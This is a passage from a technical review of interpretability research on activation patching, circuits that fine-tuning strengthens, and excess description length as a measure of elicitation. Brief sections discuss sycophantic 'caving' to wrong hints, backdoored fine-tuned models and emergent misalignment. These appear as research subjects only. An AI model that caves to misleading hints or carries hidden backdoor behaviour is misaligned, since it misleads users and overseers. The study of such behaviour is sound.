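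### Picking the best of hundreds of attempts

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and therefore 28 × 28 = 784 pairs. Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair answered it correctly, and they could choose a different pair for each question. Any procedure with that many attempts will sometimes succeed by luck. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of hitting the right answer, the chance of at least one hit is

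1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1% and n = 784, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^784, or about 54%. So an intervention that works once in a thousand attempts could appear to rescue more than half of all failures. A 0.1% chance is plausible here because a model that has just learned 1,000 facts, when disrupted by a patch, might name one of the learned answers more or less at random.

Real attempts are not independent, because neighbouring pairs of layers do similar things, and this lowers the figure by an unknown amount. The calculation shows that a success rate over all pairs is weak evidence until somebody runs the same search with a state that should not help, though it doesn't show that the rescues are luck.

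Biran and colleagues used the same any-pair rule, with 496 backward pairs in a 32-layer model and 3,160 in an 80-layer one. They give no success rate for unrelated states. The number of pairs does not fully explain their results, since the best one came from a 32-layer model. Yao and colleagues followed the same procedure.

Dai and colleagues tested unrelated states, taken from other questions, and these raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 12.4% to 19.4%. But they wrote each unrelated state into the layer it came from, which allows 28 attempts per question instead of the 784 in a full search. Those 28 attempts rescued 8% of the failed questions. If attempts were independent, 784 of them would rescue 1 − 0.92^28, or about 90%, which is more than the 43% that self-patching rescued. The true figure for a full search is between 8% and 90%, so this control doesn't show whether unrelated states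 would rescue as many questions as self-patching if given the same number of attempts.

Other evidence in the paper counts against luck. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised its facts but never learned to chain them, patching succeeded 64% of the time at the entity's name and 14% of the time at a random token. If both positions had the same search over layers, luck explains only a small part of the result, although a patch at an unimportant token may also disturb the model less. When Dai and colleagues instead took the state from a single-fact question about the same entity, the same pairs tended to work (a correlation of 0.80 across pairs), which would not happen if the successes were random.

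*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a control that looks stricter than it is. It moves states within Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, then repeats the moves with part of each state replaced by noise:

noisy state = |h| · (α · h/|h| + √(1 − α²) · u)

Here h is the original state, u is a random unit vector perpendicular to h, and α sets how much of the original remains. The state's length stays the same throughout. The test covers only patches that had already succeeded, about 65,000 of them on 100 problems, so adding noise can only lower the success rate. A patch that worked by luck would also stop working once its vector changed. To measure luck, the researchers would need to know how often noise fixes a failure, but they left out unsuccessful patches because noise might fix some of them by chance.

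The best control for selection comes from *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026), which repeats back-patching on two-step questions. The researchers tried 78 pairs of layers on one set of 210 questions, kept the two best, and tested them again. For each pair, they compared moving the question's own state with moving the state from a question with a different answer. In the first run, moving the question's own state from layer 16 to layer 13 scored 36.7%, against 29.0% for the other question's state. Moving it from layer 19 to layer 10 (19 → 10) had almost no advantage. In a second run with 420 questions, the order reversed, with an advantage of 8.8 percentage points for 19 → 10 and only 2.8 for 16 → 13.

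The paper concludes that effects of this size are not a reliable sign of where a model computes the second step. Its data support back-patching slightly more than that conclusion suggests. In a third run, on 420 new questions, 16 → 13 scored 8.6 points higher than its control (95% interval 5.0 to 12.1). So one fixed pair probably has a real but small effect, and most of the patched score also appears when the state comes from the wrong question.

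### Building the route into the weights

Dai and colleagues also tried to create the route by training, which removes the need to search for a pair on each question. Their method adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = answer loss + λ · |h_mid − h_late|² / |h_late|²

Here h_mid and h_late are the residual stream at the entity's name halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Training holds h_late fixed and changes the lower half of the network to move h_mid towards it. The training data still contain only single facts.

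With λ = 1, accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy rose less in Llama 3.2, from 8.9% to 10.6% in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 13.2% to 15.7% in the 3-billion-parameter model. Recall of single facts barely changed. The trained models beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons that used the same random seed.

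This evidence is largely free of the selection problem. The researchers picked the pair of layers using one seed of Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two seeds of that model still averaged 18.0%. For the other three models, they used the same relative depths without trying alternatives. Applying the new term to the tokens just before the entity's name had no effect, so the extra constraint alone doesn't explain the gain.

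The gain is also far smaller than self-patching suggested, at about a fifth of the improvement from self-patching in the Qwen models and less than a tenth in the Llama models. Yet on chained questions, the training reduced the relative distance between the two states as intended, from between 0.34 and 0.71 to about 0.001. The middle layer then held almost exactly the state that a patch from the late layer would have put there. If a single misplaced state were the main obstacle, this should have recovered much more of the improvement. Part of the self-patching score probably depends on choosing a different pair for each question after seeing the answer.

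One of the pilot runs also makes it less clear which layer holds the knowledge. Pulling layer 11 of Qwen2.5-3B towards layer 18 raised accuracy on chained questions from 10.2% to 15.3%, but pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. Perhaps accuracy improves when the two layers represent the entity in the same way, whichever one supplies the pattern. The looped network described earlier, which reuses its layers, had a similar advantage.

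Yao and colleagues changed the training data instead. After changing a fact, such as a person's citizenship, they trained the model on puzzles that require the new fact as one step. In one puzzle, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must name the page that mentions the person's country. Llama 3 8B then correctly answered 57.3% of the multi-step questions about changed facts, compared with 27.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the facts. The puzzles give the model practice in combining facts, so they may teach the missing step as well as connect it.

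### Routes that the model does not normally use

As the three-unit network showed, a patch along a single direction can succeed through components that the model doesn't ordinarily use in its computation. Makelov and colleagues also test for this by splitting the direction into a part that later weights cancel out and a part that they pass on, then patching only the second part. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the cancelled part, which can't carry information to the output.

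In the feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, this reduced the effect on the model's preference between two names from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, found by the same kind of search, kept nearly all of its effect, which fell from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the preference reversed on average. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider residual stream patches less prone to the illusion.

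Back-patching and self-patching also have the advantage of replacing the entire state at a position. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains that, to a first approximation, patching each part of a state separately produces output shifts that add up to the shift from patching the entire state, provided the parts are at right angles to each other. Suppose patching the whole state shifts the output by 2, and patching one part alone shifts it by 5. The rest must then shift it by about −3, and a method that searches for the part with the largest effect will pick the part that shifts it by 5. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction chosen this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Copying a whole state avoids this search, although choosing the best pair of layers is a cruder search of the same kind.

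Moving a state between layers creates a different problem, because the receiving layer may get a state unlike any it normally produces. An ordinary patch gives a layer a state that the same layer produced on another input, whereas back-patching can give layer 5 a state from layer 20. In the 8-layer network trained on invented facts, the bridge entity's state after layer 5 was almost at right angles to the form in which the lower layers take in the same entity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for units, directions or circuits that are inactive on natural states but affect behaviour when an intervention pushes the state outside its usual range.

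This objection limits what we can conclude from rescuing a half-formed circuit. A rescue still shows that the model has components that can turn the moved state into the answer, but the model's normal failure may have another cause, such as a first lookup that was too weak.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows how a repair can succeed without identifying what the repaired part does. Quirke tested attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for four things: whether removing the head harms performance on the task, whether a probe can decode the task from the head, whether restoring the head's activation undoes the harm, and whether that activation carries the computation into a different prompt.

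One head in Qwen2.5-7B passed the first three tests on questions that add or subtract clock times. Restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then copied activations from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.21. Activations from another subtraction question raised it even more, by 1.34, so the head was carrying something general about the prompt, not the instruction to add. None of the heads that passed the repair test in Quirke's main comparison transferred a computation cleanly.

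The failed transfers don't prove that the models lack such a signal, because the prompt's instructions can override a real one. A vector known to represent a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt contained explicit instructions to do the opposite.

Back-patching and self-patching repair a question with that question's own state, so they resemble Quirke's third test more than the fourth. A stricter test would be to insert a different bridge entity and predict the new answer. Yao and colleagues did this at the last token of two-step questions, for example by replacing France with China in a question about a country's currency. The answer changed as predicted 85% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. They do not report the same swap for failures that back-patching had rescued, where it would help most.

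### Finding the information without being able to release it

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) asked whether a successful transplant can become a working repair when nobody supplies the right state. Xun fixed the success criteria and the wording of each possible conclusion before collecting the data. The model was a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that reads observations of two quantities and predicts how one would respond if someone changed the other. In the hard cases, a hidden common cause makes the correlation misleading. For example, patients who take a helpful drug may die more often because sicker patients take it. The model followed the correlation in such cases, although a probe could decode the causal structure.

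Blanking out the observations inside the model shifts its answers away from the correlation. Xun took the states at the observation tokens in two middle layers from a run with the observations blanked out and copied them into an ordinary run. This reproduced 89% of the shift on average, but only 48 of 608 cases met the conditions for the test. Since copying these states works by removing a misleading signal, the ability looks suppressed rather than half-formed.

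Xun then built a version that automatically selects when to intervene and what to add. Its detector was meant to recognise the hard cases, but it fired on none of the 2,400 outputs that needed help and on about 7% of those that did not. The calibration results had shown no sign of this problem. Xun first thought the intervention did no good, and only the individual records showed that it had never run on the outputs that needed it.

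Next Xun removed the detector and intervened every time, adding the average difference between the blanked and ordinary states. To measure the effect, Xun fitted a line to the model's answers:

predicted effect = a × true effect + b

A perfect model has a = 1 and b = 0, where b measures the constant pull towards the correlation. Xun had required b to fall to 0.08 or less, but b was 0.382 without the intervention, 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength.

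Even this partial improvement may not be a move towards the causal answer, because *a* also fell, from 0.824 to 0.677 and then 0.572. At full strength, both numbers are about 69% of their original values, as they would be if the intervention shrank every answer by 31%. For a true effect of −0.3, the fitted line gives 0.13 before the intervention and 0.09 after it, so the sign is still wrong.

Xun concludes that no linear direction at this site can release the ability. The experiment tested only two strengths, and b was still falling at the higher one, so it can't establish the maximum effect. The added vector was also an average over all the observation tokens, whereas the transplant gave each token its own state. Averaging may have discarded differences between tokens that the later layers needed.

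## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, to make it better at one kind of task or to turn it into an assistant. Unlike transplanting an activation, fine-tuning changes the weights, so any connection it creates stays in place. Researchers can compare a model before and after fine-tuning to check whether the training built new components or connected ones that pretraining had formed but left unused. Even brief training could plausibly connect existing components, because if the model already computes a result, a component that uses it can form within a few training steps.

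### The same heads, working better

Much of the case for connection comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). Its prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, a base model, named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, even though arithmetic is unrelated to this task.

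Using path patching, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Three groups of heads find the position of the right box in the text and carry it to the last token, where a fourth group uses it to attend to the object. The researchers then replaced the output of every other head with its average, and did the same in the fine-tuned models without adjusting the circuit:

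| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, in small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, in all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about 0%. The original circuit therefore still accounts for most of the performance after fine-tuning, and it works better than before. But its 72 heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic training added, and the rest depends on other heads. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, and concluded that fine-tuning had inserted components. That is one possible explanation, but some of the extra heads may have played a smaller part in Llama-7B too, because path patching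 ranks heads without setting a clear limit on how many to include.

Prakash and colleagues also copied the circuit's activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, which improved its performance. They attribute the gain mainly to better information about position. In this case, training strengthened a signal that the base model's later components could already use. Llama-7B's circuit was complete before fine-tuning and worked two times out of three, so the study shows that fine-tuning can strengthen a circuit, but not that it can complete a partial one.

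### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

The closest published match to a write side without a read side is *Decoded but Unused* (2026). It compares the base version of Gemma-3-4B with the instruction-tuned version on 100 moral dilemmas from the stories *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a version that is sympathetic to the person who acted and one that condemns them. The researchers asked whether the actions were justified and computed

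shift = (Yes score − No score, sympathetic) − (Yes score − No score, condemning)

In the tuned model, the average shift was 12.18. A few dilemmas with very large shifts raise that average, but even the median shift of 6.83 multiplies the odds of "yes" over "no" by more than 900. In the base model, the average shift was 0.04 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16). Yet a probe of the base model's last token correctly identified which version the model had processed 92% of the time, almost as often as in the tuned model (97%).

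The study next measured how closely the framing aligns with the answer. At each layer, it took the average difference between the two versions' activations, the framing direction, and computed its cosine similarity with the vector for "Yes" minus the vector for "No". In the tuned model, the similarity stayed below 0.05 until layer 22 of 34 and then rose to 0.31 at layer 25. In the base model, it averaged 0.024 and never exceeded about 0.05. Two random directions in a stream of 2,560 numbers typically have a similarity of around 1/√2560, or 0.02, so the base model's framing direction is about as closely related to the answer as a random one. The paper reports that the similarity at layer 25 is 8.4 times larger after tuning, but the exact ratio means little because the base model's value is close to chance.

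In the remaining experiments, the researchers intervened in the tuned model. Replacing the last token's state at layer 20 with the state from the other version moved the answer 52% of the way from condemning to sympathetic, and 89% of the way from sympathetic to condemning. They attribute the difference to the model's general tendency to condemn.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers measured how much more each head's output pushed towards "Yes" in the sympathetic version than in the condemning one. The strongest heads were in layers 23 and 24. Replacing the top ten heads' outputs with their averages cut the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04, while replacing ten random heads barely changed it. The researchers chose and tested the heads on the same 100 dilemmas, which probably inflates the effect somewhat. They call these heads writers because the heads write towards the answer, but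 in the terms used here they belong to the read side, since they pick up the framing and turn it into a judgment.

The model also represents the framing in a separate form before the framing affects the answer. The researchers took the four directions that best captured the differences between sympathetic and condemning versions and removed any overlap with the Yes–No direction. Deleting the resulting subspace from layer 20 reduced the shift by 82%. Deleting the Yes–No direction itself reduced it by 20%, and deleting the most damaging of 20 random subspaces reduced it by 23%. By layer 28, however, deleting the Yes–No direction alone reduced the shift by 81%. We would expect this if later components read the framing in one form and write it out in another.

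| Measurement | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 92% | 97% |
| Shift in the answer | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Highest alignment with the answer | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Swapping the state at layer 20 | Not reported | Moves the answer 52–89% of the way |
| Removing ten heads | Not reported | Reduces the shift by 59% |
| Removing four directions at layer 20 | Not reported | Reduces the shift by 76–82% |

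The base model's result is good evidence that it doesn't use the information, because the probe confirms that changing the story changes the information inside the model, while the answer stays the same. It is weaker evidence that the base model had computed anything about morality. The probe was at least 85% accurate at every layer, including the earliest, so the wording of the stories may be enough to tell the versions apart. For example, in one dilemma, the man who causes a massacre narrates the sympathetic version and a boy who dies in it narrates the condemning one. When the researchers matched the versions' style and length in ten dilemmas, the tuned model's answers still shifted, but the researchers did not report probing the base model on those ten.

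The base model may also not have been answering the question. The narrow interval around its average shift implies that individual dilemmas typically moved its score by well under one point, whereas the tuned model's shifts differed between dilemmas by more than ten points. A model that treats the prompt as text to continue would produce the same result, and the paper does not state how the researchers formatted the base model's prompts. Its appendix also describes a loading fault that silently gives Gemma-3 a random final readout and makes every alignment look like noise. The researchers used their own loader to avoid this fault, but the base model's scores on some easy yes-or-no questions would help to rule out both explanations.

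Ten tuned models from three families all showed a positive shift, ranging from 3.60 to 17.75, but the study included only one base model. It also didn't add the missing route in isolation, since instruction tuning can change every weight. Tuning may have completed a half-formed circuit, or the base model may have picked up differences in wording and learned during tuning both to judge the stories and to answer questions about them.

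### A missing ability that depends on the format

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show how much prompt format can distort a comparison between base and post-trained models. They studied "caving", in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt points to a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". Four of their six base models could barely answer questions in chat format, which marks user and assistant turns, so they seldom had a correct answer to abandon. In that format, post-training seemed to increase caving in four of the models. When the researchers gave both versions plain text instead, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

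The heads behind caving also seem to exist before post-training. In three tuned models, Gupta and colleagues reset eight heads to their outputs on a prompt without the hint. This reversed 69–92% of the changed answers, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8%. They then copied the base models' query and output weights for such heads into the tuned models. Caving barely changed, so the difference between the versions is not in those weights.

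Gupta and colleagues examined the heads inside the base models less thoroughly. They reset whole attention layers in these models, and resetting the most effective layer removed about half of the caving both before and after post-training. They also reset small sets of heads in one base model, but did not patch individual heads in any of them. The copying test is also limited, because a copied head still receives its input from the rest of the tuned model. They therefore claim only that post-training does not build the circuit they identified, and say it may still change other parts of the model.

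Post-training changes when the circuit operates. Fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints raised how often it caved to hints in chat format, at least to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. The same eight heads accounted for 54–73% of the changed answers. Placing eight ordinary chat turns before the question had part of this effect without any training, raising caving from 22% to 69% on a selected set of questions. The same eight texts without user and assistant labels did not make the model more responsive to hints.

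Most of these base models already followed cues in plain text, so their cue-following was complete. Someone who tested them only in chat format and found the hint with a probe would have described a half-formed circuit. The test format is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the moral framing result.

The last stage of post-training, reinforcement learning, then made the hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues took the versions of a model from before and after this stage and swapped their attention patterns in six middle layers. They did this for two models. For hints of the form "I think the answer is B", the swap moved the hint's influence 61–73% of the way to the other version's level. As a control, they tried 20 random sets of six layers per model, and none moved it as much as 30% of the way. Earlier random sets for one model had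 moved it as much as the chosen layers did, but those sets included a layer with one of the circuit's main heads.

Of the three parts of attention, swapping only the queries had the largest effect. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened the read side by changing where heads attend. This kind of change could complete a half-formed circuit, although the circuit here already worked.

### Strengthening a circuit without changing any weights

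If eight chat turns can have some of the effect of fine-tuning, examples in a prompt might strengthen a circuit in the same way. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) traced this in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to continue a pattern of unrelated words that followed one of two rules. Under the first rule, the third word repeats the first, so after "lamp river lamp", the correct completion of "stone paper" is "stone". Under the second, the third word repeats the second word.

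Earlier work had found a three-stage circuit for this task. One group of heads represents the words by their roles in the pattern, another predicts which role comes next, and retrieval heads look up the word with that role. Gemma 2-2B followed the first rule 17% of the time with one example in the prompt, 93% with four, and 99% with ten. The model used mostly the same heads throughout, but their effects grew by up to eight times.

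Wessel tested whether the circuit could work with fewer examples by copying the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 88%, but part of the gain may come from copying the answer, because the two prompts shared some words. A test in Llama 3.1-8B avoids this problem, because copying the outputs of only the heads that predict the next role raised accuracy from 60% to 83% whether or not the prompts shared words.

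The retrieval heads can evidently turn a rule into an answer when something supplies the rule. The clearest evidence comes from prompts with no examples. Wessel averaged the output of the relevant heads into one vector per rule and added it to the residual stream at 25 times its normal strength. Gemma then followed the first rule 86% of the time, up from 1%, but only 13% of the time if Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads. A random vector of the same length did not help.

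This is the reverse of a half-formed circuit, because the reader works but its input is missing. A prompt without examples gives the model no rule to follow, so the 1% is not a failure of ability. The prompts with one example are more relevant to ordinary failures, because they contain enough information to choose between the two rules but the circuit processes it too weakly.

Wessel's results make it harder to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The same heads can have much larger effects, even though no weight has changed, because they receive a stronger signal. When fine-tuning produces this pattern, the change may be in earlier layers, or only in how the model interprets the prompt.

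### Neurons and directions that existed before fine-tuning

Feed-forward neurons allow a finer comparison than heads do, because researchers can examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream separately from what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

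*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Others misbehaved broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples (emergent misalignment), and others had picked up a preference from apparently unrelated data. The first case study concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

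That finding is evidence against the view that fine-tuning builds its parts from nothing, but a new circuit can consist entirely of old parts. Suppose a neuron adds a vector for "cat" when it fires, both before and after fine-tuning, but starts to fire on lists of numbers only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has then connected a new input to an old output. To show that fine-tuning completed a half-formed circuit, researchers would also have to find a signal that already existed in the base model but only affected the neuron after fine-tuning.

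Models trained on such narrow data may also be poor stand-ins for assistants, which are trained on varied conversations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 of these models. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations in a way that revealed its subject, even on the first few tokens of random web text. Adding this shift to the activations of a model trained to love cats made it turn a joke about a barista into one about "cat coffee". The researchers suspect overfitting, and found that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the effect. This nearly constant push towards one subject is a simpler change than a new connection between a writer and a reader.

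It also matters when researchers choose the direction or component they call pre-existing. If they find a direction by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version, fine-tuning may have created it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by constructing a set of directions from the base model alone and saving it to disk before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from models given other training on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. The later misbehaviour therefore depended on directions identifiable in advance. This does not show that the directions were unused before fine-tuning, since the base model may use them to write dialogue for unpleasant characters.

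### Training that seems to add heads

The main evidence that fine-tuning creates new circuits comes from models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) mapped the circuits of such models and called an attention head emergent if it belonged to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's. They found many emergent heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions. About half had appeared within 100 training steps, and most remained until training ended. Reinforcement learning produced only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward changed. They conclude that supervised training steadily builds new reasoning pathways, while reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of existing ones.

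However, their definition cannot distinguish a new head from an existing one that became stronger. They scored the connections between components and kept a fixed number of the highest. If the lowest score kept is 10, a head whose best connection rises from 9 to 11 counts as emergent, while one whose best connection rises from 11 to 30 does not. A head could even count as emergent without changing, if the connections ranked above its own became weaker.

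The two circuits also account for different behaviour. In the base model, Park and colleagues looked for components that favour its usual openings to an answer, such as "To determine the", over the reasoning model's. In the reasoning model, they looked for components that favour openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" over the base model's. Some of the emergent heads may therefore produce a style of writing rather than the reasoning that follows.

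Removing the emergent heads gave mixed results. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of a stronger one, the score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%, a difference of four problems. Removing about ten heads that had emerged in supervised fine-tuning often brought scores close to zero. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions also reduced every mathematics score to zero, so a collapse like this may be due to general damage.

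One experiment suggests that some emergent heads were already active in the base model. Park and colleagues identified heads that had emerged after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then halved the strength of the same heads in the base model. Its competition score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems to one, and its score on an easier mathematics benchmark rose from 56% to 63%. Halving the strength of inactive heads would have changed neither score. At least some of the heads that emerged in reinforcement learning are therefore better described as strengthened than as new. Nobody has shown whether this is also true of the larger number that emerged in supervised training.

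### A new reader or a stronger one

A study could do better by measuring every candidate head on the same prompts in both models, in a format the base model can answer, and reporting the size of each head's effect instead of whether the head belongs to a circuit. Researchers would have to take the first measurement before any fine-tuning, or they might mistake a weak reader that had just begun to form for one that had always been there.

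The researcher could then amplify the signal in the base model. If the writer adds 10 units and the reader passes on 2% of them, the output changes by only 0.2, but amplifying the signal 50-fold raises this to 10. If the reader passes on none of the signal, amplification has no effect. Gupta and colleagues ran a version of this test by scaling two base models' attention to a hint from zero to four times its normal level. The hint's influence rose at every step in one model and at every step but the last in the other, as expected if a working route is already present.

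In a real network, almost no connection is exactly zero. Random directions in Gemma-3-4B's residual stream have a typical cosine similarity of 0.02, the same as the weak reader in this example, so a strong enough signal will affect almost every component by chance. Amplifying a signal is therefore evidence of a weak reader only if it produces the appropriate answer more often than an equally strong random vector does.

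Swapping weights between the base and trained models would test the same distinction more directly. If the trained model keeps its ability after a researcher restores a head's original weights, training did not create the ability in that head. If the ability disappears, the researcher can put the trained head into the otherwise unchanged base model. If the base model then gains the ability, it was already producing a signal the trained head could use. A failure would be ambiguous, because the head might also need changes in earlier layers. For moral framing, the researcher would first confirm that the base version of Gemma-3-4B can answer yes-or-no questions, then copy the ten heads into it from the tuned version.

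## Telling a released ability from a newly taught one

Examining components before and after fine-tuning is slow and only works if researchers know where to look. A simpler approach is to measure how much training the improvement required. A single example that makes a model good at a task can hardly have taught it the entire skill, whereas a model that needs a hundred thousand examples to improve as much probably had to learn something it lacked.

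The number of examples is a crude measure of how much training adds to a model, because one example may contain a single digit and another several pages of reasoning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it in bits instead. They call training elicitation when it brings out an ability the model already had, and teaching when it has to create the ability.

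### Excess description length

If a model gives the right answer probability p, its loss on that question is −log₂ p bits. This is also the length of the best code for sending the answer to someone who has the same model. An answer with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1 takes 0 bits.

Suppose Alice has n questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have identical copies of a model. Alice sends Bob the first answer, using a code based on the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way and go on to the next question. The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trains on that example. When training is over, the final model has an average loss of L_test on new questions. The excess description length, or EDL, is

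EDL = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) − n · L_test

The subtraction removes the loss that would remain even with the final model. This leaves the information that the model learned from the answers and can use on new questions.

In this example, two models each train on eight questions with four options. Both start with a probability of 25% for the right answer and end with 71% on new questions, which is a loss of 0.5 bits:

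| | Losses on the eight examples, in bits | Total | 8 × L_test | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Model B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 | 13 | 4 | 9 bits |

Model A and model B have matching test results both before and after training, but model B absorbed 4.5 times as much information. Training seems to have elicited an existing ability in model A and taught model B a new one.

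Researchers can compute EDL from an ordinary training log and a test set. Donoway and colleagues prove that it is never negative on average, as long as the training steps do not make the model worse on new questions. EDL depends on the training procedure, so comparisons are only fair between runs that use the same one. For example, with the same model and data, a lower learning rate makes the losses fall more slowly and can raise the EDL.

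### What the toy models predict

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show how EDL behaves. In one, the answers to the questions are random. A model may memorise all of them, but this does not help it answer new questions, so the two terms of the formula are equal on average and the EDL is zero.

In another case, which represents elicitation, a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, each of which gives a different answer to the first question. That answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and identifies the rule, so later answers take no more bits. The EDL stays at 3 bits however many more questions the model answers. On average, a label can't carry more information about the rule than the label's own entropy, because the information two quantities share never exceeds the entropy of either. Donoway and colleagues say that a label with little entropy, such as a yes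 or a no, can carry far more. A surprising yes or no can carry several bits, but then the expected answer carries less than one.

For teaching, they imagine a task made up of K separate lessons. A question costs Δ bits more if the model has not yet met its lesson. With n examples drawn at random, the EDL per example is approximately

EDL/n = (KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

With Δ = 2 bits, a task with 100 lessons compares as follows with a task that one example settles:

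| Examples | EDL per example, one lesson | EDL per example, 100 lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 100 | 0.02 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 179 | 0.01 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.002 bits | 0.20 bits |

Donoway and colleagues propose using the change in EDL per example to tell elicitation from teaching. It falls from the beginning in elicitation but first rises in teaching, because early lessons help little with new questions until the model has seen many of the other lessons.

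Two things can obscure the pattern. A model may have to learn an answer format, such as starting with "The answer is", which produces quick early gains unrelated to the ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the words of the answer. An improvement may also be large but limited to a few questions. If training saves 5 bits on 1% of questions, the average saving is only 0.05 bits, so EDL can be low even when the model has learned a considerable new skill.

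A deeper problem is that these toy models measure how many separate things the training must supply, which isn't quite the same as whether the model already had them. Training would produce the falling curve if it taught the model one simple new rule, and the rising curve if it released a hundred old abilities that each needed their own example.

### Experiments with known starting points

Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and on a model trained on simple children's stories. The two curves appeared as predicted in arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and the EDL fell to nearly zero when the experimenters shuffled the answers. *Bits That Count*, which tests the same measure, reports that a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock much of a model's maximum performance.

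In the most informative experiment, the researchers created the prior knowledge themselves. They taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operators, before training it on a related task that it would otherwise have had to learn from scratch. The curve then fell instead of rising, and the information needed dropped by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good causal evidence that prior knowledge lowers the EDL, but it doesn't show that a low EDL always comes from prior knowledge.

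Another way to measure how much training added is to count the parameters that had to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) puts the storage capacity of full fine-tuning at about 3.95 bits per parameter. At that rate, a hundred parameters hold about 400 bits, as much as 50 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold the knowledge needed for a broad range of tasks, so most of that knowledge must have been in the model already.

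LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights alone. Donoway and colleagues report that it starts to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when eliciting an existing ability, but only above 1 bit when teaching a new one. If storage alone set the limit, it should be the same in both cases. They acknowledge that no theory yet explains these thresholds.

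### Facts that a model almost knows

EDL is poorly suited to isolated facts. Learning the code for one medical symptom doesn't help a model predict the code for another, so EDL measured on new symptoms would be close to zero no matter how many codes the model had learned. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) measured the speed of learning instead.

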